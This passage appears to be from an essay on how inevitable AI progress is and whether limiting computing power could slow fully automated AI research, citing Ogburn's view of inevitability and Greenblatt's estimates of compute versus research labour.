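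Ogburn's view that inevitability is a matter of degree fits this record better than either extreme. If OpenAI had never existed, another company would probably have built similar models within a few years, because many companies could get the parts and the chips and serve the same demand. The speed of development and the safeguards were much less certain.

More automation could reduce that freedom. Today a manager who wants to slow a project can move its researchers to other work. Anthropic expects that if AI did all the research, the pace would depend almost entirely on computing power and how efficiently AI systems used it. People would still own the data centres and decide how much of their capacity to use for research, so computing power is the obvious thing for companies or governments to limit.

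How well a limit would work depends on the same disputed question of whether experiments are a weak link. By Greenblatt's formula, halving the computing power for research would slow software progress by about 27 per cent, and AI could make up the loss by raising research labour by 76 per cent. If experiments are a weak link, extra labour can make up for less of the lost computing power, and beyond some point it can't make up for any more.
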